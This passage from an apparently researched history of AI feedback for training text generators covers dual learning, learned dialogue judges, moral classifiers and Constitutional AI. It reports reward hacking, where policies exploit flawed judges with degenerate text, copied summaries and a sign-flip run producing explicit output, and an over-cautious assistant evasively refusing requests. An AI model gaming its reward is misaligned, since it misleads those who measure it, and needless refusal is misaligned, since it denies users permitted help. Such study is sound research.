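| 12 million sentence pairs | With dual learning | 32.1 | 29.8 |
| 1.2 million sentence pairs | Imitation only | 25.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.2 million sentence pairs | With dual learning | 28.7 | 27.5 |

In French-to-English translation, dual learning with a tenth of the human translations did as well as training by imitation on all of them. Microsoft later used dual learning in the Chinese-to-English news translator described in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018).

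All the scoring models here were first trained for other tasks. The language models learned from ordinary text and stayed fixed, while each translation model was trained to translate and then also used to score the other's output. So by 2016, learned models were supplying the entire reward for a program that wrote free text, without human ratings.

The scores still didn't fully measure translation quality. As Xia and colleagues point out, the French side can't check whether *m* is correct because it never has access to *s*. The second translator's score shows only that *m* preserves enough information to recover *s*. In principle, the two translators could earn a high recovery score by copying the English sentence unchanged or developing their own code. The language model should prevent this, but the researchers set α to 0.005, so its influence was slight. A French sentence a million times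 less probable than another loses only about 0.07 points of reward, which a 7% higher chance of recovering the original would offset. The initial training on real translations presumably did more to prevent such shortcuts.

### Simulated ratings

Another approach was to ask people to rate translations, which takes much less work than writing them. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, wanted to know whether a translation model could learn from ratings as unreliable as people's. They simulated the ratings to avoid the cost of a full study with human raters.

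Each simulated rating began as the BLEU score of a single sentence. The researchers then distorted the score in three ways to resemble human ratings: they rounded it, as a five-star scale does; raised it to a power, to imitate harsh or generous raters; and added random noise, whose size they estimated from real ratings of 7,200 translations. People agreed fairly well about very good and very bad translations but much less about mediocre ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, the noise had a standard deviation of about 6 for a translation scored 10 and about 33 for one scored 50.

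The translation models had first been trained by imitation on TED talks. With undistorted scores, one pass of reinforcement learning then raised BLEU on new text by 1.8 points for German to English and 0.9 for Chinese to English. Noise comparable to that in human ratings reduced the gain on the sentences used for reinforcement learning by about 30%. Rounding the scores had little effect as long as at least six different values remained, and the models improved even with only two. Harsh ratings did serious damage only when they were extreme.

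These results support the claim that the algorithm can tolerate noise. They provide much less evidence about replacing human raters, because the simulated ratings contained no independent judgment. Calculating BLEU requires a human translation of the sentence, which ratings are supposed to make unnecessary. Everything useful in the score came from that reference, and the distortions could only remove information. The simulated rater marked down translations worded differently from the reference, even when a human rater could recognise them as good. The synthetic oracle of Christiano and colleagues had the same limitation. Nguyen and colleagues also measured success with BLEU, so their experiment could not reveal translations that scored well but people would dislike.

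### Ratings of 800 translations

Kreutzer and colleagues used real ratings a year later. An earlier attempt by Kreutzer and others, with 148,000 star ratings from users of a shopping site, had given disappointing results, and they suspected that the ratings were unreliable. This time they recruited university students who knew German and English and compared two ways of collecting their judgments. Sixteen students rated 800 translations of sentences from TED talks on a 5-point scale. Another 14 saw the same translations in 400 pairs and chose the better one or said they had no preference.

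The researchers fitted a reward model to each set of answers. The model for the 5-point scores learned to predict the average rating, corrected for each student's tendency to give high or low marks. For the pairs, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues had done. They then used each reward model to train a translator that had learned from other kinds of text and had already scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks.

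| | 5-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.23, or 0.28 after correction | 0.24 |
| Raters' agreement with their own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Strength of the reward model's correlation with an automatic quality measure | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BLEU of the translator after training | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The 5-point ratings gave a gain of 1.1 points, against 0.8 for the pairs. Kreutzer and colleagues had expected people to find comparisons easier, and the students did, slightly, but their comparisons were no more reliable overall. The students found it hard to choose between two similar translations or two equally bad ones. A choice doesn't show whether both translations were good or both were poor, and with comparisons there is no obvious way to correct for a rater's habits. The second reward model also had less to learn from,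 since 800 translations make only 400 pairs. RLHF later relied mostly on comparisons, and a study with 30 students is too small to show that this was a mistake.

The reward model made the ratings more useful. When the researchers trained the translator directly on the 800 rated translations, it reached only 27.5, because it could learn nothing about translations that nobody had rated. During training, they also kept the translator close to its most probable wordings so that its sentences stayed similar to the reward model's examples. The drift penalty in RLHF serves the same purpose.

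It is less clear how much the students' ratings contributed. To avoid overfitting, the reward models also learned from 90,000 other translations scored with BLEU, a fixed formula, and these made up about four fifths of their training. When the researchers replaced the students' 5-point ratings with scores calculated from reference translations, the translator reached 28.2, practically the same result. Their main comparison includes no reward model trained on the 90,000 BLEU scores alone, so it can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the extra data. The researchers measured the gain with automatic metrics and did not report whether people preferred the new translations.

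### Judges fitted to ratings of conversation

BLEU was too poor a measure of chatbot replies, so researchers trained models to predict people's ratings of them. Lowe and colleagues built one called ADEM, an automatic dialogue evaluation model. They collected ratings from 1 to 5 for 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations, some written by chatbots and some by people. A network already trained to predict replies turned the conversation, the chatbot's reply and a human reference reply into lists of numbers, and ADEM learned only how to compare these lists. It gave higher scores to replies that suited the conversation and resembled the reference.

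On new replies, ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.44 with people's ratings, compared with 0.07 for BLEU. But when Lowe and colleagues left one source of replies out of the training data, the correlation on replies from that source averaged only 0.13. They also expected ADEM to overrate vague replies, because people often give such replies high marks for being appropriate. They built ADEM to compare chatbots and did not train a chatbot on its scores. ADEM also needed a reference reply, so it could not have been used in a live conversation.

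In *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019) used model judges to train a dialogue response generator. Their data came from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which members of the public talked to university teams' chatbots. Annotators answered four yes-or-no questions about each reply in more than 15,000 conversations: whether it was comprehensible, on topic and interesting, and whether they would want to continue the conversation. Networks learned to predict the four answers without being given the written questions.

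These judges were not very accurate. Their scores had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with a general rating of each reply. The judge for interest was right 83% of the time, but always answering "no" would have been right 84% of the time, because people called only 16% of replies interesting.

Yi and colleagues used the judges in two ways. In the first, a separate network used the judges' scores to choose among 15 candidate replies from the chatbot. In the second, they added the judges' scores to the chatbot's training objective, alongside ordinary imitation, and kept the judges fixed. They avoided reinforcement learning by giving the judges a probability-weighted blend of possible words instead of a single chosen word. Because a blend can change by small amounts, the judges' gradient could reach the chatbot directly.

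| Method | Coherence (1–5) | Engagement (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.34 | 1.80 |
| Judges' scores added to training | 2.36 | 1.87 |
| Choice among 15 candidates | 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Both | 2.55 | 2.31 |

People's ratings hardly changed when the judge models only influenced training, and improved more when the judge models helped choose among finished replies. The larger gain did not come from the judge models alone, because the network that chose the replies had also learned to favour those with high BLEU scores.

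### AutoJudge

Deriu and Cieliebak (2019) found a much greater difference between choosing and training in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*. They had five chatbots talk to copies of themselves, each starting from the same 100 openings taken from Twitter, which produced 500 conversations of ten turns. Three people rated each of the 5,000 turns from 1 to 5, and a model called AutoJudge learned to predict the ratings. Unlike ADEM, AutoJudge needed no reference reply.

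AutoJudge's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with people's ratings. The correlation between two human raters was only about 0.40, but AutoJudge had the easier task of predicting a label that combined three people's ratings. When Deriu and Cieliebak left one chatbot out of the training data and tested AutoJudge on it, the average correlation was still 0.54.

The researchers first used AutoJudge to choose among the five chatbots' replies at each turn. People gave the resulting conversations an average rating of 3.47, compared with 3.31 for the best single chatbot. The researchers then used AutoJudge's scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. Over 80 episodes, the total reward per conversation rose from 21.74 to 37.41, but the conversations were often incoherent or, in the researchers' words, "completely useless".

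Deriu and Cieliebak think the main cause was a gap in AutoJudge's training data. The five chatbots were all fully trained, so people had never rated some kinds of very bad reply, such as empty replies, repetitive ones, or the same reply to everything. AutoJudge tended to score these highly. This did no harm when AutoJudge only chose among the five chatbots' replies, because it had learned to rate replies of that kind. Reinforcement learning was not limited to those replies, and it moved towards ones that AutoJudge overrated. The test on unfamiliar chatbots had not revealed the problem because those chatbots were also fully trained and wrote similar replies.

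The researchers added artificial examples of bad replies to AutoJudge's training data, but its correlation with people's ratings fell to 0.50 and the reinforcement learning did not improve. They did not report collecting new ratings of the replies that the policy was producing, which the Cambridge dialogue group had done with its callers in 2016.

This is an early record of reward over-optimisation in a program that writes free text. It came a year after Ibarz and others reported the same failure in Atari games, a year before OpenAI measured it in summaries, and three years before researchers described its course with a formula. The evidence is weaker than in those cases because Deriu and Cieliebak published no human ratings of the conversations at different stages of training, so it is unclear whether the chatbot improved before it got worse. They suspected that the problem began with bad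 replies from the first phase of reinforcement learning. They also expected other learned measures of conversation to have the same weakness, and left open how to prevent it.

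## Language models trained with preference models and moral classifiers, 2019–2021

In 2019, OpenAI trained a text-generating policy against a learned reward model, with much better results than the useless conversations that reinforcement learning against AutoJudge produced that year. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters already trained to predict text on a large collection of web pages. The policy and the reward model both began as copies of GPT-2, so neither had to learn English from the ratings.

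The team set GPT-2 four tasks. In two of them it continued a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. In the other two it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. Labellers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best, and the reward model learned from their picks through a version of the Bradley-Terry formula for more than two options:

P(labeller picks *i*) = exp(*r*ᵢ) / [exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂) + exp(*r*₃) + exp(*r*₄)]

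If one output scores 1 and the other three score 0, the formula gives it a 48% chance. The policy's reward also included the drift penalty that OpenAI later used for its Reddit summariser.

For the book passages, labellers preferred continuations from a model trained with 5,000 picks per task to the original GPT-2's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description. A model trained with 20,000 picks did no better.

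Summarization was harder. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model produced summaries that labellers preferred to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news, but it had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Labellers slightly preferred a program that just copied the source's first three sentences. Their instructions told them to mark down inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The reward model fit the labellers' choices, but those choices did not match what the researchers wanted.

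### A sentiment classifier as the labeller

To test the method under controlled conditions, the team also replaced the labellers with a "mock labeler", a small network trained on Amazon product reviews to tell positive ones from negative ones. It scored each continuation by the logarithm of the odds that the text was positive, so a text with a 90% chance of being positive scored about 2.2 and one with a 50% chance scored 0.

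In some runs, the researchers used the classifier's score directly as the reward. In others, they used the classifier in place of human labellers. A program picked the continuation that the classifier scored highest, and the researchers trained a reward model on these picks, then trained GPT-2 against the reward model. With 20,000 to 60,000 picks, this second method worked nearly as well as using the score directly.

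The indirect route had the same stages as RLAIF. The 2017 runs with the synthetic oracle did too, but that oracle only compared scores defined by a game's designers. This classifier was trained on reviews, and no person had rated the continuations. It produced preference labels three years before Anthropic's language model did, but for a different purpose. The researchers wanted to know how many questions they would have to ask people, and they needed a labeller whose true preferences they could look up.

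Knowing the true score also let them calculate the best possible policy for a given drift penalty:

π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β)

The ideal policy weights the starting model's probability for each continuation *y* of a passage *x* by the exponential of its score divided by β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If two continuations are equally likely at first and one scores a point higher, a β of 0.5 makes that one *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. This happens even when the extra point is the judge's mistake, so a weak penalty magnifies the judge's errors. With no penalty, GPT-2 earned its reward with strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

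Ziegler and colleagues then asked labellers to compare continuations from a model trained on the classifier's judgments with those from a model trained on 5,000 human picks. Labellers preferred the model trained on human picks in 77% of cases. The researchers don't analyse the gap, but the classifier had learned from product reviews, and a positive review has little in common with a cheerful scene in a novel. The labellers also had written instructions to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and to reject sexually explicit or offensive text even if it was cheerful. The comparison somewhat favoured the human labels, because the same labelling company provided the training picks and judged the results.

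Because of the rule about explicit text, the reward model had learned to give such text low scores. A programming error then reversed the signs of both the reward and the drift penalty during an overnight training run, so GPT-2 was rewarded for producing what raters found offensive. By morning it was answering every prompt, however innocent, with fluent sexual content.

### Better labels, and their cost

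Stiennon and colleagues blamed the copying on the quality of the labels. For their Reddit summaries, they collected comparisons in large batches, gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered questions in a chat room. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Summaries from the larger policy, which had 6.7 billion parameters, beat the human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length.

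The labels took thousands of hours to collect, and more of them would have improved the reward model only slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons raised its accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8.

Careful labelling also didn't prevent over-optimisation, as the garbled summary about gymnastics showed, even though the preference model had been trained on tens of thousands of human comparisons of the kind of text it scored. A model trained on entirely different data would have less to keep its scores accurate.

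### Goofus and Gallant

*Goofus & Gallant* is a comic strip that has appeared in an American children's magazine since 1940. It shows two boys in the same everyday situations, in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used the two characters as ready-made labels. They took 1,387 sentences from strips dated 1995 to 2017, replaced the boys' names with pronouns, and marked each sentence as normative (in keeping with social norms) if it described Gallant and non-normative if it described Goofus.

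They trained several classifiers on half of the sentences. The best one, based on BERT, a language model made for analysing text, classified 91% of the other half correctly. Twenty people who tried the same task agreed with the comic 82% of the time.

The classifier was much less accurate on other kinds of story. On sentences from *Plotto*, an old catalogue of plots for writers, it was right 74% of the time. The published precision and recall figures imply that about three quarters of those sentences had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done equally well. On plot summaries of science fiction shows, the classifier was right 65% of the time. Frazier and colleagues then trained it further on sentences from each source, labelled by crowd workers, which raised its accuracy to 84% for *Plotto* and 87% for science fiction.

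### GPT-2 trained on the classifier's verdicts

In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) replaced the reward model used by Ziegler and colleagues with this classifier, and they describe the change in those terms. Their work, which first appeared in January 2020, is one of the closest precedents for using another model's feedback to train a language model to be harmless.

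They used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and first trained it on a collection of stories so that it would write in that style. They then repeated four steps:

1. GPT-2 reads a sentence from the collection and writes the next one.
2. The classifier gives the new sentence a verdict *C*, which is 1 for normative and 0 for non-normative.
3. The program calculates a loss from the verdict.
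4. GPT-2's parameters change to reduce the loss, and it continues the same sentences again.

The loss for a sentence *s* is:

loss(*s*) = *L*(*s*) + ρβ [1 − *C*(*s*)] *L*(*s*)

*L* is the usual training loss for a language model, the negative logarithm of the probability that GPT-2 gave each correct word, averaged over the words. The constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and β falls by 0.05 each round so that the changes become gentler. The second term is zero for an acceptable sentence. If *L* is 3 and ρβ is 2, an acceptable sentence has a loss of 3 and an unacceptable one has a loss of 9.

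Peng and colleagues call this policy-gradient reinforcement learning. The name fits partly, because GPT-2 learns from judgments of whole sentences it wrote. But a standard policy gradient makes a sentence more likely after a good judgment and less likely after a bad one. Here a bad judgment only multiplies the word loss, and the published description does not specify which words count as correct. If they are GPT-2's own words, reducing the loss would make a rejected sentence more likely, which is the opposite of what the experiments found. If they come from the original stories, the method is closer to imitation, with extra weight wherever GPT-2's own attempt was bad. The code that the researchers ran may also have differed from the printed formula. In either case, the method used no comparisons and no PPO, and the ordinary word loss kept the text coherent in place of the drift penalty.

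To measure the effect, Peng and colleagues had at least three crowd workers judge each new sentence and took the majority view. The table gives the share of sentences that described non-normative behaviour before and after training with the classifier.

| Stories | According to the classifier | According to people | Relative fall, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life (ROCstories) | 64.2% → 26.4% | 58.5% → 22.6% | 61% |
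| *Plotto* plots | 81.3% → 59.2% | 72.9% → 53.1% | 27% |
| Science fiction summaries | 35.1% → 15.8% | 26.6% → 18.3% | 31% |

The headline cut of 27% to 61% is therefore relative. People's judgments are better evidence than the classifier's, because GPT-2 had trained on the classifier's verdicts. The two agree closely on everyday stories, but for science fiction the classifier's count fell by 55% and the people's by only 31%, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from sentences the classifier wrongly accepted. The samples were small, with about 50 sentences per model for everyday stories and *Plotto*. The drop from 58.5% to 22.6% is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The other two drops are a little over twice their standard errors.

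### How much of the judge came from the comic

The comic-trained classifier did not transfer well to everyday stories, so Peng and colleagues collected new human labels for them and trained a separate BERT classifier, which produced the best result. For *Plotto* and science fiction, they trained versions of the comic classifier further on sentences from those sources. These judges fall between borrowed and fitted, because people had labelled text of the relevant kind in all three cases but nobody rated the sentences that GPT-2 wrote during training.

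Peng and colleagues also tried a classifier trained on a public set of online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. They used it to train two versions of GPT-2 that had already been trained to write such comments. For the version trained only on toxic comments, the share of output that people judged toxic fell from 57.0% to 30.7%. For the version trained on an even mix of toxic and non-toxic comments, the share fell from 33.0% to 28.8%. With 200 sentences per model, this smaller drop could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that the classifier improved the second version.

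A story can also describe bad behaviour without doing harm. One sentence that counted as non-normative was "He considers himself morally superior to his family because he is wealthy", which a novelist might well need. The classifier read each sentence alone, so its label could not reflect whether the story condemned the behaviour. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it could also miss bad behaviour that looks innocent out of context. Sentiment would have been an easier substitute to use, but a worse one. In a sample of 600 science fiction sentences, a sentiment measure and the norm classifier agreed only 53% of the time.

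### Moral judges for agents in text games

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) then used the same comic classifier to judge actions. They built three small worlds in which an agent reads a description of its surroundings and picks a command from a list. In one, a superhero can stop a bank robbery by persuasion or, more quickly, by violence. In another, a post office clerk earns points for stamping forms and loses the chance to earn some of those points by helping customers. Crowd workers wrote short descriptions of each action for the classifier to judge.

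The researchers compared two ways of using the classifier's scores. For some agents, they changed the reward by multiplying the points for an action by its score. For another agent, they kept the ordinary reward but used the scores to adjust the agent's preferences among the available actions just before it chose one.

Changing the reward worked well in the superhero world, where the agents learned to take the peaceful route almost every time. It failed in the post office, where the agents hardly ever helped anyone, because helping a customer earned no points and multiplying zero by any score still gives zero. The agent with changed preferences did help customers, but it earned only about 40% of the highest task score. The researchers also tried a loss based on that of Peng and colleagues, but training with it generally had trouble converging.

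The classifier did not distinguish acceptable actions from unacceptable ones very well in these worlds. On average, it rated descriptions of shooting the robbers as more acceptable than descriptions of walking south. An agent could also learn to be violent or peaceful depending on which crowd worker's descriptions of the same actions the classifier was given.

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test, using 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s. A team of students spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labeling every morally significant action on a severity scale from 1 to 3, with murder at 3 and theft at 2. The researchers used these labels only for evaluation, because they wanted to know whether agents could behave well without such dense human feedback. When experts played the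 games efficiently, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

The agent had three learned parts. A version of GPT-2 proposed commands, and a second network estimated each command's value *Q*, meaning the points it would eventually lead to. The judge was RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, with further training on short scenarios labelled as morally acceptable or not. It read each command as a sentence, such as "I take the purse.", and scored how immoral it was. The agent then used an adjusted value:

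*Q*′ = *Q* − 10 if the immorality score is above a threshold, and *Q*′ = *Q* otherwise

If taking the purse has a value of 6 and opening the door a value of 4, an agent without a judge takes the purse. If the judge flags taking the purse, a penalty of 10 lowers that action's value to −4 and the agent opens the door instead, so the penalty is large enough to work almost as a ban.

| Agent | Immoral actions per game, weighted by severity | Share of the available points earned |
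|---|---|---|
| No judge | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Judge lowers the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Judge changes the choice | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Human labels lower the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Human labels change the choice | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The judge reduced immoral behaviour by 39% with almost no loss of points. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, but that seems to be how much higher the agent scored for immorality without a judge (about 65%). The last row, where the agent used the human labels, shows that most of the remaining immorality came from the judge's mistakes. On a hard set of moral questions, the judge was right only 63.4% of the time. All the agents earned under 4% of the available points, so the experiment provides little evidence about more capable ones.

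Lowering the reward is closer to RLHF. The agent loses half a point each time the judge flags an action, and it gradually learns to avoid such actions. But if the game awards five points for a theft, the agent still gains four and a half, which probably explains why even perfect labels left an immorality score of 1.26. Banning the choice avoids this problem, but the judge has to run for as long as the agent plays, because the agent's learned values never include the penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that lowering the reward also lets the judge take an action's consequences into account. Before the choice, the judge has only a command such as "I open the valve.", which may be harmless or deadly.

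### Preferences that people had already expressed

Anthropic published its first work on language assistants, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, in December 2021. Askell, Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, and expected to train it against a preference model, their name for a reward model. Good human comparisons of responses were expensive, so they looked for cheaper data to start with.

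Researchers found training data for preference models on public websites. Readers of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, vote on answers, and Reddit users vote on comments. Wikipedia editors undo vandalism, which leaves a damaged and a repaired version of the same article. The researchers turned these records into millions of pairs, each with a better and a worse text, and trained preference models on them with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then trained the models further on thousands of comparisons for a particular task, such as OpenAI's Reddit summaries or questions about ethics.

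For models above about a billion parameters, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy when there were only 500 task-specific pairs, and it still helped with 5,000. It helped even when the website data had little to do with the task. Labelling each text as good or bad worked better than teaching the model the full ranking, perhaps because a model taught one site's ranking had to unlearn it before it could learn another.

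In one variant, Askell and colleagues kept the better Reddit comment in each pair and replaced the worse one with a comment written by a language model, so no human had to judge the worse text. They assumed the human text was better. Preference models trained on these pairs did better on two later tasks than those trained on pairs of human comments, and had mixed results on ethics. Both tasks also included text written by models, so part of the advantage may have come from learning to tell model text from human text.

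This work shows how a preference model could first learn about quality in general from data that nobody had labelled for that purpose. People still supplied most of the judgments, through votes and edits, and the researchers trained the final models on labelled data for each task. They described reinforcement learning as the next use for preference models but did not train an assistant that way in this paper.

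Two of the researchers wrote 14 conversations between a person and a helpful assistant to serve as an example of good behaviour for training models. A language model given these conversations as context behaved more like the assistant, and a copy could then learn to make the same predictions without them. Neither people nor models rated the copy's answers, since it learned by imitation.

### A judge that takes its question in words

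None of these models could apply a new standard from a description alone. The comic classifier had to be trained on examples of Goofus, and the preference models on comparison pairs. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested whether ordinary language models could apply a described standard without examples.

They gave the model a piece of text in quotation marks, followed by a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and the word "Answer:". The model's next-word probabilities supplied the verdict:

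P(threat) = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.1, the estimate is 0.75. The researchers could ask about something else by changing only a few words. They tried six descriptions, including "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language" and "sexually explicit language".

The texts were sentences written by GPT-2. The smallest model tested, also a GPT-2, did no better than chance. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and the largest version of Google's T5, with 11 billion, averaged 87.3%. The ability therefore grew with model size and did not depend on training in moral judgment.

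These figures measure agreement with another model, because the correct answers came from Perspective, an online service that scores text for toxicity. In an earlier study, the correlation between Perspective's toxicity scores and people's was only 0.65. The test also left out borderline cases, since it used only the 10,000 sentences that Perspective scored highest and the 10,000 it scored lowest for each description. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from the prompt made almost every model perform much worse.

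Schick and colleagues used the models' knowledge to change what they wrote, again without training. At each word, their program compared two sets of probabilities. One was for the text so far, and the other was for the same text after an introduction announcing that it would contain, for instance, a threat. Any word that the introduction made more likely was suspect, and the program reduced its probability by a factor of:

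exp[−λ × (probability with the introduction − probability without it)]

If a word has a probability of 0.02 normally and 0.07 after the introduction, then with a λ of 50 the factor is exp(−2.5), or about 0.08, so the word almost disappears. With a λ of 100 and prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of continuations that people judged to have a given undesirable quality fell from 25.2% to 12.7%, averaged over six qualities. Their fluency ratings did not fall.

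The method did not change the model's parameters. Like the ban in the text games, it worked only while the extra components were running.

### What nobody had yet connected

By the end of 2021, most parts of harmlessness training from model feedback existed separately. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on preference labels from a classifier. Peng and colleagues had used a learned classifier of social norms to change what a language model wrote, with no person rating its output during training. Schick and colleagues had shown that a general-purpose model could recognise toxic text from a short description, and its answer was a number between 0 and 1 that could have served as a reward. None of these experiments asked a model a question in words and used the answer to train the model that had written the text.

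It is unclear how well T5 would have worked as a judge for RLHF at the time. It could separate the worst sentences from the most harmless, but RLHF requires choosing between similar responses, and nobody had tested T5 on that. Training would also have pushed the policy toward text that T5 wrongly accepted. If removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" was enough to change its verdicts, there was probably a lot of such text.

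The models used as judges were also given too little text to assess an assistant's reply. The norm classifier read one sentence, and the judge in the text games read one command. A reply can be polite in every sentence and still explain how to build a bomb, and whether it is harmful often depends on the request. Askell and colleagues had written that an assistant should refuse to help with dangerous acts, but this was a goal for the whole project, and no model yet used it to compare two replies to the same request. A year later, Constitutional AI used a model to make such comparisons based on written principles.

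## Language models as the source of preference labels, 2022

Three papers from 2022 are too late to count as precedents, but they show what the earlier systems lacked. In June, OpenAI researchers used a language model to help people find flaws in text. In October, another OpenAI group used a reward model instead of human labellers to measure over-optimisation. In December, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* had a language model choose between an assistant's replies and trained the assistant on those choices.

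### Critiques that help people judge

The 2018 proposals for debate and recursive reward modelling assumed that models could find flaws that human judges would miss. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries that answer a question about one aspect of a text. In one example, the last words of a story reveal that its king is "Minecraft Steve". An answer about the setting mentioned only a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom is in a video game.

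The model learned to write critiques by imitating human ones. Labellers then listed all the flaws they could find in a summary, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's critiques on screen. They listed about 50% more flaws with the critiques.

To check whether labellers were accepting bad criticisms, the researchers also had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries judged about the same share of criticisms valid with the model's help (71%) as without it (73%).

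The critiques also lowered people's ratings of the model's own summaries, which averaged 5.6 on a 7-point scale from labellers working alone and 4.9 from those who saw critiques. A reward model fitted to the unaided ratings would therefore have learned to overrate such summaries. But Saunders and colleagues did not train a summariser on the assisted ratings, and people still made every judgment.

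They also asked the model whether a summary had any flaw, and calculated its verdict from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Even large models seemed to detect flaws that they could not explain in a critique. Training on a model's verdicts can use this ability, but it gives people no explanation to check.

### A reward model in the humans' place

Researchers had often observed reward over-optimisation but had rarely measured it carefully. To trace how quality rises and falls, they would need human labels at many points in many training runs, and many labels at each point because the differences between neighbouring points are small.

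Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by treating a reward model's scores as the truth. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from *InstructGPT*. The experiment had three steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold model scored them, and a program recorded the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
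2. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, called proxies, to 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how good the responses really were.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n*, has the policy write *n* responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score *R* then followed these formulas:

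Best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy's average score is 0. The constant α represents the gain from optimising, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation reduces that gain. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4 in a reinforcement learning run. The gold score is 1 at a distance of 1 and peaks at about 1.8 at a distance of 4.5. It then falls to 0.8 at 10 and reaches 0 at about 12. Beyond that distance, the policy is worse than before training, even though the proxy's score is still rising.

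Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then matched the results for values up to 60,000. In reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller β and about the same α, so quality peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

The KL penalty, a usual remedy, worked no better than stopping the training early, since policies at the same distance had about the same gold score with or without it. The researchers caution that this may depend on their settings. Another usual remedy is to collect fresh labels. If training covers the same total distance in *k* equal stages, each with a new reward model, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. In the example above, two stages would raise the score at a distance of 10 from 0.8 to about 3.6. The researchers did not test this prediction,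 which assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage.

Earlier researchers had also used automatic labellers to test their methods, such as the synthetic oracle of 2017 and the sentiment classifier of 2019. The gold model was a more realistic substitute for a person because it had learned from people's rankings of the same kind of response. It could still misjudge an answer, as it did with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, a small proxy rated "A sponge" highest, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top response was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas describe how a proxy departs from the gold model but leave out any further gap between the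 gold model and what people want.

### Why Anthropic wanted a different judge

Anthropic had already trained an assistant with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant into harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "harmful" meant.

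The resulting assistant was often evasive. When asked how to get rid of homeless people, it replied only "I'm sorry. I won't respond". After one such question, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had favoured evasive replies to harmful requests, so the preference model learned to reward evasion. Correcting this with human feedback would have required new instructions and a new set of labels.

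For *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues first checked whether language models could judge replies well enough. They used 438 pairs of replies, about half of them new and deliberately difficult, including some in which a harmless but more helpful reply should be preferred to an evasive one. The models did better when they reasoned step by step. At 52 billion parameters, they performed almost as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that larger models would match them.

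### First phase: critique and revision

The method has two phases, and the name RLAIF refers only to the second. In the first, an assistant trained only to be helpful rewrites its own harmful replies. One of the examples begins with a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi:

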